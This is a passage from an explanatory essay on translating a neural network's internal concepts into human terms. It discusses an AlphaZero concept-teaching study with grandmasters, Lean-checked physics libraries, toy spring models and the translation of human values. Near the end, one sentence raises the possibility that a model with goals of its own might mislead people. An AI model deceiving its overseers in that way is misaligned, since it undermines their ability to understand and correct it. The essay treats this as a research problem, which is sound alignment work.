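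They defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that is stronger along its chosen line of play than along inferior lines. They counted a concept as teachable if it helped a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for them better than activations from human games did.

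Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for gains and losses in those proportions, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests. The study also had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut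 and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or definitions. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to the same square, which made a later queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster who learns to find such moves may have acquired AlphaZero's concept or a different one that leads to the same moves. With Q and P, researchers could also teach people by example, then compare what those people learned with the secret formulas.

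### Comparing theories with checked proofs

A proof can cover every state, including those that test trajectories miss. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) proposes shared libraries of physics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One such library, Physlib, already covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory and other areas. The paper calls for libraries to include proofs that two formulations are equivalent under stated assumptions, or to record exactly where they differ. If two formulations are proved equivalent, physicists could use a result proved in one formulation in the other. If a network produced the Hamiltonian in Q and P, a checked proof could establish that x = Q + P² obeys a = −4x at every state.

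They also suggest testing definitions by their symmetries, special cases and limits, much as programmers test software. For example, a machine-made theory of gravity should give Newton's orbits for slow bodies in weak gravity. AI systems can help write such tests, though Krippendorf and colleagues find these systems better at proofs than at choosing definitions.

A checked proof doesn't establish that its definitions describe the intended physics, so someone still has to compare them with the physical system. If a theory mislabelled Q as the position of the mass, Lean would still accept every valid proof about Q. The translation that runs half a second ahead would also pass, because it too obeys a = −4x.

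### What a spring cannot test

A method that recovers Q and P for a spring might fail on a large model of an open-ended world, because a spring has only two variables and nothing outside it matters. Christiano and colleagues consider clean mismatches between physical theories useful as examples but don't expect them to be the usual problem. They worry more about messy internal computations that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

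Physics is a good test because researchers know the answers beforehand, but this also lets them adjust their methods until the methods work on known examples such as springs. Keeping some formulations hidden until the methods are final would help with this problem. It would not help when a model's concepts are really new, because nobody will have a known formula to compare them with.

Unlike the spring network, a model with goals of its own might also mislead people. Christiano and colleagues treat goal-directed computation inside a model as a separate difficulty. They were unsure whether matching the model's concepts to ours was 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining problem.

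Human values may be the hardest concepts to translate. Force has an equivalent in Lagrange's mechanics because Lagrange's and Newton's formulations have to give the same motion. No similar requirement guarantees an equivalent for fairness or harm, and two translations could agree about every physical fact but disagree about whether an outcome was fair. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.
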